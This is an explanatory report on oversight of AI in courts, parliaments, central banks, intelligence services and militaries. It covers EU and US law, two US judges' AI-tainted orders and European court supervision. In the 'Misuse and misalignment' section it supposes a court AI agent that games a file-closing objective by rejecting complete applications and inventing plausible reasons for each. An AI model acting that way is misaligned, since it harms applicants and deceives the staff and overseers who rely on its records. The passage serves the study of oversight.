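# Oversight of AI inside courts, parliaments, central banks, intelligence services and militaries

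## Why some institutions stand outside ordinary AI supervision

Courts, parliaments, central banks, intelligence services and armed forces are public bodies that ordinary regulators cannot freely inspect or direct. Constitutions and statutes give judges, legislators and central bankers independence so that the government of the day cannot pressure them. Secrecy laws keep outsiders away from intelligence and military work. A body with either kind of protection is a shielded institution. Since 2024, shielded institutions have used AI to help draft rulings, analyse intelligence, support monetary policy and select military targets. Their protections are much older than this software but now cover it too.

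### What an ordinary regulator can do

The European Union has the most developed system for supervising AI. Its 2024 AI Act relies on national market surveillance authorities (the kind of body that removes unsafe products from sale) and on the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, sets out the AI Office's powers over the companies it supervises.

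The Office can act on a complaint or on its own initiative. It can request information informally, and the company may decline to answer but risks a fine if it answers falsely. It can also issue a formal decision that obliges the company to reply. Its inspectors can enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if someone obstructs them. It can order the company to give access to the AI system and explain it, and it can bring in independent experts. If it suspects a breach, it sends the company preliminary findings and hears its defence, and then can order a fix and impose a fine. A company that stalls faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The Office publishes its decisions, including names and penalties.

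An external supervisor is a body like this, outside the institution it watches and able to make demands, inspect, and issue orders or penalties. Public bodies are not automatically exempt from such supervision, since the regulation provides for investigations into a public authority's data or AI system. But many of the duties that supervisors would enforce do not apply yet. The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including some tools for the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, European supervisors hold some strong powers but have no duties in force to apply them to.

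The United States has no equivalent regulator. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, comes closest for the federal government's own AI. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system in use and switch it off if it does not comply. OMB can request the documentation but cannot issue fines. The reviewer of each assessment, though described as independent, works for the agency under review, and the agency's own chief AI officer can waive requirements if the waiver is reported.

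### The case for independence

Suppose a regulator could use powers like the AI Office's on a court. Judges decide prosecutions, tax disputes, deportations and election challenges, and the government may be a party in any of them. An inspector who answered to a minister could demand the prompts and drafts behind a judgment the minister disliked, or open an investigation the week before a ruling. This could influence later cases without anyone telling a judge what to decide, because other judges would notice which rulings attracted inspections.

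In a real case that did not involve AI, Poland's government created a disciplinary chamber for judges. In July 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the disciplinary regime broke EU law, partly because the chamber lacked guarantees of independence and judges could be disciplined for the content of their rulings.

Giving a regulator power over courts would also be circular, because it would be inspecting the people who decide whether its own inspections are lawful. Under the 2026 regulation, the AI Office must ask a judge for permission to carry out an on-site inspection wherever national law requires it, and the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase the Office's fines. The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already make some allowance for this problem.

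AI rules can also be political. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Both come from President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The memorandum does not bind courts. Even a reader who approves of both principles might not want the next president's budget office to decide which models a federal judge may consult.

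Parliaments claim exemption from outside supervision on the basis of privilege, the rule that a legislature governs its own proceedings. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 bars any court or outside body from questioning what members say and do in parliamentary proceedings, and the US Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause gives members of Congress similar protection. A legislature exists partly to hold ministers to account, but ministers commonly appoint the heads of regulators. Supervision by those regulators could expose records that a minister would want to see, such as those left when a member uses an AI assistant to summarise a whistleblower's letter or prepare hostile questions.

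Parliamentary privilege has limits, however. In *R v Chaytor* (2010) the UK Supreme Court held that it did not protect members of parliament from prosecution over false expenses claims, because claiming expenses is not a parliamentary proceeding. By the same reasoning, the case for protecting a parliament's payroll software is much weaker than the case for protecting a tool that drafts amendments. The same distinction applies in courts, where deciding cases, which lawyers call acting in a judicial capacity, is separate from managing buildings and staff.

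The argument for exempting central banks from ordinary AI supervision is economic. A government facing an election gains from low interest rates now and may be out of office when the inflation arrives. Many countries therefore leave rate decisions to officials with fixed terms, and the EU treaties forbid the European Central Bank and national central banks from taking instructions from any government. An AI regulator could interfere with rate decisions indirectly, by suspending an inflation model whose forecasts supported a rate increase, or by demanding the model's output days before a decision, when a leak would move markets.

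A government might plausibly use a regulator this way. In August 2025 the director of the US Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates mortgage finance, accused Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, of mortgage fraud and referred her to the Justice Department. President Trump, who had been demanding lower interest rates, cited the referral when he announced her dismissal. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued. The housing agency had no role in monetary policy, but it was useful because its director was loyal to the president and it had a file on a central banker.

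These arguments are serious, but they are all objections to who controls the supervisor. They count against a regulator that answers to ministers, but much less against a supervisor that ministers can neither appoint nor dismiss, or a peer body such as a council of judges. They also have little bearing on how institutions buy, test and secure software, as opposed to how people use it to make decisions.

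### The case for secrecy

Intelligence services and armed forces argue instead that disclosure itself causes harm. People who learn which patterns a surveillance system flags can avoid them. An enemy who learns how recognition software identifies a tank can build better decoys. Foreign services share material on condition that the recipient keeps it secret, and stop sharing when it leaks.

AI strengthens part of this argument. The Office of Management and Budget warns agencies that models "may reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop them". An agency that gives an inspector a model it trained on intercepted messages could therefore be disclosing some of those messages.

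Still, secrecy justifies limiting and vetting the people who inspect these AI systems, but it is a poor reason to have no inspection at all. An inspector under government control threatens a judge's independence however discreet the inspector is, whereas an inspector with a security clearance can examine secret material in a secure room without exposing it. Several countries have therefore created expert review bodies that are independent and have legal access to secret material.

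Governments also stretch national security claims to cover welfare programs. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes two cases. Spain used a program called BOSCO to decide who qualified for help with electricity bills. Civio, a civil society group, asked for its source code in 2018, and the government refused, citing national security. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that reason in 2025 and ordered access. In Serbia, the equality commissioner asked to see the algorithm behind social benefits and was refused on the same grounds. If a government can claim national security over an electricity subsidy, who gets to test the claim matters as much as the claim itself.

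### What the laws exclude

Article 2(3) of the AI Act protects "the competences of the Member States concerning national security", whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the task. It also excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as suppliers market them or anyone uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion also applies to any type of entity, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. The July 2026 amendments changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this one.

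The exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force uses the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies, as Vogiatzoglou (2024) points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception*. Under the Act's preamble, the same is true of a military system put to civilian use, even temporarily. A supplier with both kinds of customer may therefore need two versions of a product, one compliant and one not. Vogiatzoglou doubts that building a separate, exempt product will often pay, and suspects that the exclusion may matter more as a show of power than in practice. That may be too optimistic about agencies that build their own tools or can afford bespoke ones.

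The preamble justifies the exclusion by citing the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of member states, and adds that international law is the better framework for lethal force. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, find this partly persuasive for a country like the Netherlands, whose intelligence law already requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithms. They find it far less persuasive for states whose intelligence services have a record of questionable practices, and they note that international humanitarian law, if it is enforced at all, tends to be enforced years after the harm.

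The legal basis is also open to challenge. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telecommunications data, the Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. Vogiatzoglou reads the court as exempting only purely governmental activity, so that measures imposing obligations on private firms stay within EU law. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, and Vogiatzoglou expects the dispute to continue until someone brings a case. Other laws cover part of the gap. EU data protection rules still apply when, for instance, an agency's system runs on data that internet providers collected, and the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security.

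The AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, treats national security and defence differently. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's democratic institutions. A state can still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty altogether, so states do not have that choice for their armies.

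The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* is not yet in force because it requires five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The EU is not a member state, so all three member-state ratifications are still missing.

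In the United States, M-25-21 covers executive agencies, including independent regulatory agencies, which by statute include the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors. It does not cover Congress, the federal courts, or AI "being used as a component of a National Security System". Federal law defines national security systems as those used for intelligence work, code-making and code-breaking, military command, weapons, or anything else critical to a military or intelligence mission, as well as systems that handle classified information. Routine payroll and personnel software does not count, even at the Pentagon.

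Further exemptions depend on the institution rather than the AI system. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the memorandum's minimum risk practices, though the budget office encourages them to. So even when an intelligence agency's AI falls outside the national security definition, the agency can skip the testing and impact assessment that would be required of the Department of Agriculture, for example. Intelligence agencies and the Defense Department also do not have to publish an inventory of their AI uses.

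The companion memoranda contain similar exemptions. M-25-22, on buying AI, exempts components of national security systems, as the National Law Review notes. The Office of Management and Budget's M-26-04 also exempts them but encourages agencies to apply it where practicable, and it expires in December 2027 unless the director extends it. For the exempt systems, both M-25-21 and M-26-04 refer to "other policy", chiefly documents from the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a further White House directive, from June 2026, that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of their models against foreign adversaries.

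The national security exemption covers more domestic activity than its name suggests. *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, a Just Security article on the Biden administration's draft of the policy, objected that the exemption covered significant parts of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. It proposed holding security agencies to the same baseline as other agencies, with narrow, public exceptions for specific needs.

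### What US freedom of information law reaches

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Like M-25-21, it stops at the edge of the executive branch.

| Institution | M-25-21 | Freedom of Information Act |
|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Congress | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Federal Reserve Board | Applies | Applies, with exemptions for bank examination records and internal deliberations |
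| Intelligence agencies | Applies in part: no minimum risk practices, no inventory, no national security systems | Applies, but agencies may withhold classified records |
| Defense Department | Applies in part: no inventory of uses, no national security systems | Applies, but the department may withhold classified records |

Nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to find out which AI tools a federal judge's chambers used. A requester can ask the Central Intelligence Agency about its tools but will probably get little, because Congress has excused the agency from searching many of its operational files.

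The Act also gives access only to records that exist. In August 2026, the National Archives, the government's records authority, told agencies how to treat AI material in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (Graham (2026), *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). The guidance covers the duty to keep records, not requests for them, but that duty limits what a request can obtain. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt that an employee saves in an agency system and circulates probably is one. A log (a stored account of who used a system, when, and what it did) that an employee switches on only to jog her own memory is probably a personal file, so long as she neither shares it nor relies on it for a decision. Conversations stored on a supplier's servers may never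 count as the agency's records. Someone investigating a bad decision two years later could therefore find a memo about it but no record of how AI helped to write the memo.

### Three gaps and five questions

When people say that "nobody oversees" AI in these institutions, they sometimes mean that no rule applies. For example, the AI Act does not cover a European army's targeting software, so no AI-specific rule binds it unless national law provides one.

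Other institutions are subject to rules that no outside body enforces. The Pentagon, for example, has a substantive directive on autonomy in weapon systems, but the Pentagon itself applies it.

In other cases, an outside overseer exists but lacks the access or the skill to do the job. The Serbian equality commissioner had a mandate but could not see the algorithm. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an expert review body for counterterrorism programmes, had access but few technical staff. The Brennan Center's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* (2024) described the board's access to classified material as workable, but identified only one technologist among its 25 staff at the end of 2023.

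The cures have little in common. A new statute does nothing for a watchdog with one technologist, and ten more technologists cannot help where the law gives them nothing to enforce. Five questions help to tell the gaps apart in a particular institution:

- Who may look?
- At what?
- When?
- With what expertise?
- What can they compel or publish?

The oversight board was far better placed than the EU's AI Office to get access to secrets, but far worse placed for everything that happens after access. According to the Brennan Center's 2024 account, it had five members, of whom only the chair worked full time, and little technical expertise. It could see agency documents and speak to staff, but only on counterterrorism, and the law did not explicitly guarantee it access to training data, test results or the models themselves. It could advise on new policies before agencies adopted them, though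 its best-known work examined surveillance programmes already running. It could recommend that an agency stop a programme but could not order it to. Since its creation it had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-ups.

### Misuse and misalignment

Besides error, supervisors have to look for two different kinds of wrongdoing. One is misuse, which means that people use an AI system for a purpose that is unlawful or outside their authority. For example, an intelligence officer with legitimate access to an AI search tool misuses it by looking up where a former partner lives, even though the tool works as its makers intended.

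A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what its developers and lawful users intend. Suppose a court has a backlog of appeals and installs an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself, to clear it. Its training rewarded closing files, so it starts rejecting complete applications as incomplete and enters a plausible reason for each. No staff member asked for this or knows it is happening.

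A reviewer could detect the officer's search by comparing a log of users and queries with the officer's assigned cases. That log would not help detect the court agent's conduct, because every user behaved properly. For that, the reviewer would need a record of the agent's actions, a sample of the rejected files, and enough technical skill to question the agent's stated reasons.

Existing rules address misuse and error more than misalignment. The Office of Management and Budget's list of AI risks includes inaccurate or discriminatory output, use of a system for unsuitable tasks, and outsiders tricking a system into a wrong classification. It does not include a system working against its users' intentions, unless one stretches "unreliable" to cover that. The European Union comes somewhat closer, since "unpredictable model behaviour" is among the risks that its high-risk requirements address.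 But it has postponed those requirements until December 2027 or later, and Article 2(3) exempts military and intelligence systems from them.

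## Two US federal judges and the court orders drafted with AI

In July 2025 two federal trial judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material. Staff in both judges' chambers had used AI, though neither judge said so at the time. The fullest accounts are letters the judges wrote three months later at a senator's request, so most of what the public knows is what the judges chose to disclose.

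### The two orders

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey was hearing a lawsuit by investors who accuse CorMedix, a drug company, of misleading them about its progress towards regulatory approval. The company asked him to dismiss the case, and on 30 June his court issued an opinion refusing. On 22 July a lawyer for the company sent Neals a list of errors in the opinion, which Senator Charles Grassley (2025) later set out in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they say they never made, including a claim to have "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". It also attributed quotations to earlier decisions that do not contain them, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss certain cases that they had in fact dismissed, so precedents that supported the company appeared to count against it.

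The company's lawyer did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals did not mention it either. In his order of 23 July, he wrote only that the opinion had been "entered in error" and told the clerk to remove it. In August he issued a corrected opinion with the same result.

On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order (a short-term emergency measure) that stopped the state from enforcing a law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. Grassley (2025) listed the order's errors in a separate letter to Wingate. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the statute, made factual claims the record did not support, and referred to declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the case.

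The Magnolia Tribune, a Mississippi news site, reported that lawyers on both sides noticed the mistakes. The state's lawyers consulted the plaintiffs and asked for a correction two days after the order. Wingate replaced the order the next day with a version that carried the original date. The state then asked him to preserve the first version on the docket, the court's public list of filings, and to explain what had happened. He refused on 1 August, calling the mistakes "clerical" and adding, "No further explanation is warranted."

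Both judges gave explanations in October. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, which broke the rules of both his chambers and the intern's law school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. Both judges said that their chambers normally put every draft through several rounds of review, including citation-checking software, and that somebody had posted an early draft before any of this review. Wingate explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to check facts rather than an error in legal reasoning.

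The New Jersey intern's conduct was misuse in the sense used earlier, because it exceeded the intern's authority. Wingate did not say whether his clerk had broken any rule.

### What the Senate inquiry obtained

Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, which oversees the federal courts. On 6 October he sent Neals eight questions and Wingate nine. He asked them to identify each AI tool and its version, describe the human review, explain the cause of every misstatement and say why the original ruling had disappeared from the public docket. He also pointed out to Wingate that the court had made a lawyer in another of the judge's cases explain under oath how non-existent citations got into a brief.

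The judges were not under oath, and they answered selectively. Neither judge gave the tool's version, went through the errors one by one, or said whether he had read the draft himself or who had posted it. Some sentences in the two letters are nearly identical, including one saying the draft "should have never been docketed", which suggests that the judges or their advisers had coordinated. The committee published no prompts, chat records or logs to compare with their accounts.

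Such records might have answered some open questions. Legal research with ChatGPT would explain invented quotations from court decisions, but it does not obviously explain invented statements by the company's executives. Either the intern also asked ChatGPT about the facts, or ChatGPT supplied them unprompted, or someone else made the mistake. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* confused the matter because it said both judges had admitted that staff used AI "to draft" the orders, which is more than Neals had said.

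Grassley was also mistaken when he complained that Neals's corrected opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one. Neals replied by quoting a footnote that did. But in that footnote the court said only that it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", and did not mention false quotations or AI.

Both judges declined to put the original rulings back on the docket, saying someone might cite them by mistake. The clerks' offices keep copies, and in each case lawyers had also attached the flawed ruling to a later filing. Still, the inquiry achieved a good deal, though it consisted of only two letters. Wingate had told the parties in August that he owed them no explanation, but by late October he had named the tool and described how his clerk used it.

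### The new safeguards

Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written one and tightened his review of drafts. The ban covers legal research and the drafting of opinions, though he distinguishes generative AI from ordinary research tools with AI built in, which he considers unavoidable. A written rule is harder to misunderstand, but it does not help a judge detect violations, and the intern had already ignored two earlier rules.

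Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft before it reaches him, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it. Printing the cases is a good defence against fake precedents, but it would not have caught any of the errors on Grassley's list, which concerned parties, a statute, facts and witnesses. A second clerk might have caught them, but only if the draft had reached that clerk, and in July a draft went straight to the docket.

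Other judges thought Neals had overreacted. In Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard, who uses AI for first drafts of some orders, recommended embracing the technology. A ban also does nothing to reduce delay, which harms litigants too. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas said that after issuing a 130-page decision he had written in the traditional way, he experimented by having an AI tool draft the findings of fact from the public filings. He estimated that with such help the parties could have had a decision in two months instead of ten.

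### Who else could have acted

The Administrative Office of the US Courts, the judiciary's central administrative body, can advise judges and collect information, but it does not discipline them. It sent the Senate the two judges' letters along with one of its own.

The Judicial Conference, a body of senior judges under the Chief Justice, sets national policy for the federal courts. The proceedings of its March 2026 meeting record that one committee was still consulting five others about whether to switch on generative AI in the courts' legal research products (Judicial Conference of the United States, 2026). Another committee approved a policy requiring courts to follow a security logging standard. Security logs can help after a breach, but they would not normally show what an intern asked ChatGPT, and would show nothing if the intern used a personal laptop.

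The Judicial Conduct and Disability Act offers a more direct route. Anyone can file a complaint with the regional appeals court, and its chief judge can also open one without a complainant. If the chief judge does not dismiss the complaint, a committee of judges investigates, and the circuit's judicial council can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases. The council cannot remove a judge appointed for life. The Act also excludes complaints about the merits of a ruling, so a complainant would have to argue that the judge failed to supervise staff or misled the parties afterwards. Most of this process is confidential, so the public may never learn whether anyone complained about Neals or Wingate.

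Appeal courts can overturn bad rulings, but these two orders were hard to appeal. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss must usually wait until the case ends to appeal, which can take years. Parties normally cannot appeal a temporary restraining order because it lasts only a short time. The Mississippi case became easier to appeal when Wingate replaced his restraining order with a longer-lasting injunction in his *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2025), but by then the invented witnesses no longer appeared in his ruling.

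Congress can question judges, change the law, cut budgets and impeach, though impeachment would be far out of proportion to a bad draft. The next bill on AI in the courts dealt with speech-to-text software rather than the drafting of orders. In March 2026 members of both parties proposed a task force on the use of that software in federal courts, The Tate Record reported. The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts Act of 2026* (2026) would sensibly reserve places for specialists in court records and civil liberties, and exclude people who work for AI suppliers from the 11 seats for members outside the federal government.

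Several bodies could have acted, but none was responsible for finding out what happened inside the two judges' chambers. The federal judiciary has no inspector general and no court-run AI supervisor like those in some other countries.

### The interim guidance

On 31 July 2025, eight days after both judges withdrew their rulings, the Administrative Office sent all federal courts interim guidance on AI. A task force had been preparing it since earlier that year. A spokesperson refused to give reporters the text, according to FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*. The main public source for the guidance is a summary that the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) gave Grassley in its October letter.

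The letter describes the guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidance permits judges and staff to use AI and experiment with it. It warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI, such as deciding cases, and advises "extreme caution" with novel legal questions. It recommends that judges and staff independently check all AI output and consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. It also states that they remain accountable for the work, and encourages individual courts to define the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

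Most of this is good advice, and following it would probably have prevented both embarrassments. But a litigant cannot complain that a judge ignored a suggestion, especially when the document containing it is unpublished.

By September 2026 the 2025 guidance was still unpublished, and nothing had replaced it. Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the task force, said its 24 members had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, including that guidance. More recommendations would follow within a year and then go to the Judicial Conference, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report.

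In the meantime, each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy, as Rodriguez explained in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). He called the courts "woefully deficient" at vetting AI tools and training judges to use them. He and two other judges have founded a consortium to help with both, and about 350 judges had joined by June. Membership is voluntary, so it may mostly attract judges who are already interested.

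### How many judges use AI

The best available survey is by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025, they emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 judges drawn from 1,738 active federal judges, keeping each type of judge in proportion. They received 112 replies (22.3%).

| Survey question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Have used at least one listed AI tool in judicial work | About 62% |
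| Use one daily or weekly | 22.4% |
| Use AI for legal research | 30.0% |
| Use AI to draft orders, opinions or other case documents | 1.8% |
| Use AI to inform decisions | 4.5% |
| Formally prohibit AI use in chambers | 20.4% |
| Have no official policy for chambers | 24.1% |

Even if the 112 respondents were a random sample, the headline figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The sample may also have been skewed, because AI enthusiasts might have been keener to answer, or judges might have been wary of admitting to AI use six weeks after the Neals and Wingate letters appeared. Only six appeal judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeal courts.

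The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Fifteen judges said they did not use AI in their work, although they had answered an earlier question by saying they used at least one of the listed tools, in three cases weekly. The most popular tool was Westlaw's AI research feature, which 38% had used. Yet three months later the Judicial Conference's committees were still debating whether to enable generative AI in the courts' research products. Perhaps some judges had access by other means, or the judges and the committees were counting different features. Either way, the judiciary's leaders do not seem to have known exactly what judges were already using.

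Judges know still less about their staff's use of AI. Several respondents wrote that they did not know whether or how people in their chambers used it, and Jaitley and colleagues think respondents were more likely to under-report staff use than to over-report it. If someone had asked Neals in early June 2025, he would presumably have answered in good faith that nobody in his chambers used ChatGPT for research.

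### What opposing lawyers can catch

In both cases, lawyers caught the errors through the long-standing adversarial process of American courts, in which each side has a motive to find fault with anything that hurts its client. The lawyers had no access to the AI tools or drafts and did not need it, because a company knows what its executives said and the parties to a lawsuit know who they are. Catching the errors took two days in Mississippi, while the false opinion in New Jersey stood for three weeks.

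The process works less well when lawyers use the same tools carelessly. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) describes a civil case in Mississippi in which both sides cited fake, AI-generated cases. The judge caught them, punished four lawyers and cancelled the trial. If the judge's staff had also relied on AI, it is not clear who would have noticed the fake cases.

When an AI tool summarises court documents, its omissions are harder to catch than its inventions. Suppose a clerk asks a tool to summarise a long brief, the summary leaves out the fourth argument, and the judge rules without mentioning it. The lawyer who wrote the brief will notice, but judges often pass over arguments they consider weak, so she cannot tell whether the judge rejected hers or never saw it, and she has no right to inspect the summary. An omission is even harder to catch if the tool drops one damaging admission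 from 900 pages of testimony, because nothing will seem to be missing from the ruling.

AI tools connected to a legal database can reduce fake citations, as Jaitley and colleagues point out, but mistakes in summarising what a court held are harder to eliminate and may persist longer. Judges are also exploring AI for procedural histories, jury instructions and questions to ask at hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). If the AI fails to suggest a question and the judge therefore never asks it, nobody can find the omission by checking a source.

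People without lawyers filed 49% of appeals last year in the federal appeal court for the western states, and their filings were often handwritten. InternetUA reports that the court uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. This helps people whose handwriting court staff might struggle to read. But if the software skips a line, only the person who wrote the filing is likely to know, and they may never see the typed version.

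A slant across many rulings would be harder still to find. Take a hypothetical research tool that describes employers' evidence a little more favourably than workers' evidence. Each ruling would fall within the range of reasonable decisions, and each losing worker would see only their own. If the tool were popular, it could tilt rulings the same way in hundreds of courtrooms, many more than a single prejudiced judge could affect. Axios reports that Magistrate Judge Maritza Braswell, one of the consortium's founders, worries that the attention to invented cases distracts from problems such as bias.

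### Does appeal make special supervision unnecessary?

A sceptic could reply that long before ChatGPT, tired clerks misread briefs and judges signed drafts they should have read more carefully. The legal system deals with such mistakes by requiring judges to give written reasons and letting the loser appeal. An appeal court can correct a mistake without knowing whether it came from a clerk or a chatbot. On this view, an AI inspector would threaten judicial independence and catch few mistakes that appeals would miss.

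This reply is right about many errors. Appeal courts decide questions of law afresh, so they can reverse a ruling that misstates a precedent, whatever caused the mistake. The reply is strongest when a well-funded party has lost a final judgment on a legal point and the judge has fully explained the decision.

Appeal is a weaker safeguard for emergency and preliminary orders, including the two that started this affair. It is also weaker for findings of fact and matters of discretion, where appeal courts defer to the trial judge because they assume the judge has weighed the evidence personally. That assumption may be false if the judge worked from an AI summary, and the appeal court will not know. Many litigants settle before an appeal or cannot afford one.

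Written reasons also become less informative when AI can write them. A judge who has to justify a decision sometimes discovers that the justification does not work, but a language model asked to support a given outcome will usually produce a plausible argument. The corrected New Jersey opinion is similarly hard to interpret. Neals reached the same result without the false quotations, which may mean that they never mattered or that he was reluctant to reverse his earlier ruling. An appeal court could decide whether the new reasons are sound, but not which explanation is correct.

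Appellate judges also can't detect a pattern on appeal, because they see one case at a time. To find a slant in a research tool, someone would have to compare hundreds of rulings and know which ones relied on the tool. Judges have no general duty to record that they used one, and the interim guidance asks them only to consider disclosing it.

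## Courts that supervise their own AI: the EU, England and Wales, and Brazil

In the United States, nobody had the job of finding out what happened inside the two judges' chambers. Other judiciaries have given all or part of that job to judges. Ministers do not control a body of judges, so it avoids the main objection to an outside regulator. Its usefulness depends on what its members can see and whether they will act against colleagues.

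### Data protection in European courts

The oldest part of the European arrangement concerns personal data. Case files are full of it, so any AI tool that reads them is processing personal data. Article 55(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation stops data protection authorities from supervising "processing operations of courts acting in their judicial capacity". Courts must still obey the regulation, and Recital 20 in its preamble suggests that "specific bodies within the judicial system" could check that they do.

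In *X, Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (C-245/20, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how much of a court's work counts as judicial capacity. At a hearing of the Dutch Council of State in October 2018, a journalist approached a litigant and his representative, holding papers from their case that showed the representative's name and address and the litigant's national identification number. The Council's communications department had lent reporters copies for the day. The two men complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which replied that it had no power over the matter.

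The Court of Justice agreed with the authority, despite the litigant's argument that a communications department is not a court. It held that Article 55(3) covers everything a court does with personal data in the course of its judicial activity, wherever outside supervision could influence the judges "directly or indirectly". Deciding what to show reporters about a case met that test, so using a tool to summarise case files or suggest precedents almost certainly does too, though running a court's payroll software does not.

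The litigant also argued that Article 55(3) was invalid because nothing obliged states to replace the authority with another supervisor. The judges answered that lawmakers had meant to free courts only from supervision by an external authority, not from all supervision. This is a weak answer, since recital 20 says only that it "should be possible" to create an internal body.

The original complaint led to a change, but it was dealt with by the president of the division that had handed out the papers. The authority forwarded the complaint to a committee that advises the Dutch administrative courts on data protection, and the committee forwarded it to the president, who had already confirmed the practice in a letter. He treated the complaint as one about his own letter, consulted the committee and published a new policy on access to documents.

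### Who supervises in practice

*Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Custers, Louis and colleagues, 2022) compared data protection supervision of courts in 30 European countries, using legal research and a 2020 survey of data protection authorities, 20 of which replied. In 18 countries, the authority supervised a court's administrative work and left its casework to the judiciary. Eight others, including Belgium, Bulgaria and Latvia, excluded the whole court from the authority's supervision or limited that supervision in some other way. The results for the remaining four were inconclusive.

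| Country | Who supervised personal data in court cases in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Ireland | A judge chosen by the Chief Justice |
| Spain | The General Council of the Judiciary |
| Denmark | The president of the court concerned, with appeal to a higher court |
| Bulgaria | An inspectorate elected by a two-thirds majority of parliament |
| Latvia | Mainly the Ministry of Justice |
| Slovakia | The Ministry of Justice for inspections, the data protection authority for proceedings |
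| Belgium and Malta | No designated body |

Latvia had barred the independent regulator from supervising judicial work but allowed a minister to do so, contrary to the purpose of Article 55(3). Slovakia had allowed both, although Article 55(3) is meant to exclude the regulator. Belgium and Malta lacked the internal supervision that the Court of Justice would rely on two years later. Some of these countries may have changed their rules since.

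Portugal had a cleverer arrangement for criminal justice data. Its data protection authority could examine data and processing logs only through two of its commissioners, a judge and a public prosecutor chosen by their professions' councils. The arrangement did not cover court cases, which the judiciary supervised itself. But the same design could work for AI, because it gives an expert regulator access through people judges have reason to trust.

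### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act (Annex III, point 8) classes AI systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or with applying the law to particular facts. The Act's preamble excludes ancillary work such as anonymising judgments. Suppliers must build high-risk systems to log automatically, and organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. That would be long enough for the logs to help an inquiry like Senator Grassley's, which began about three months after the faulty orders.

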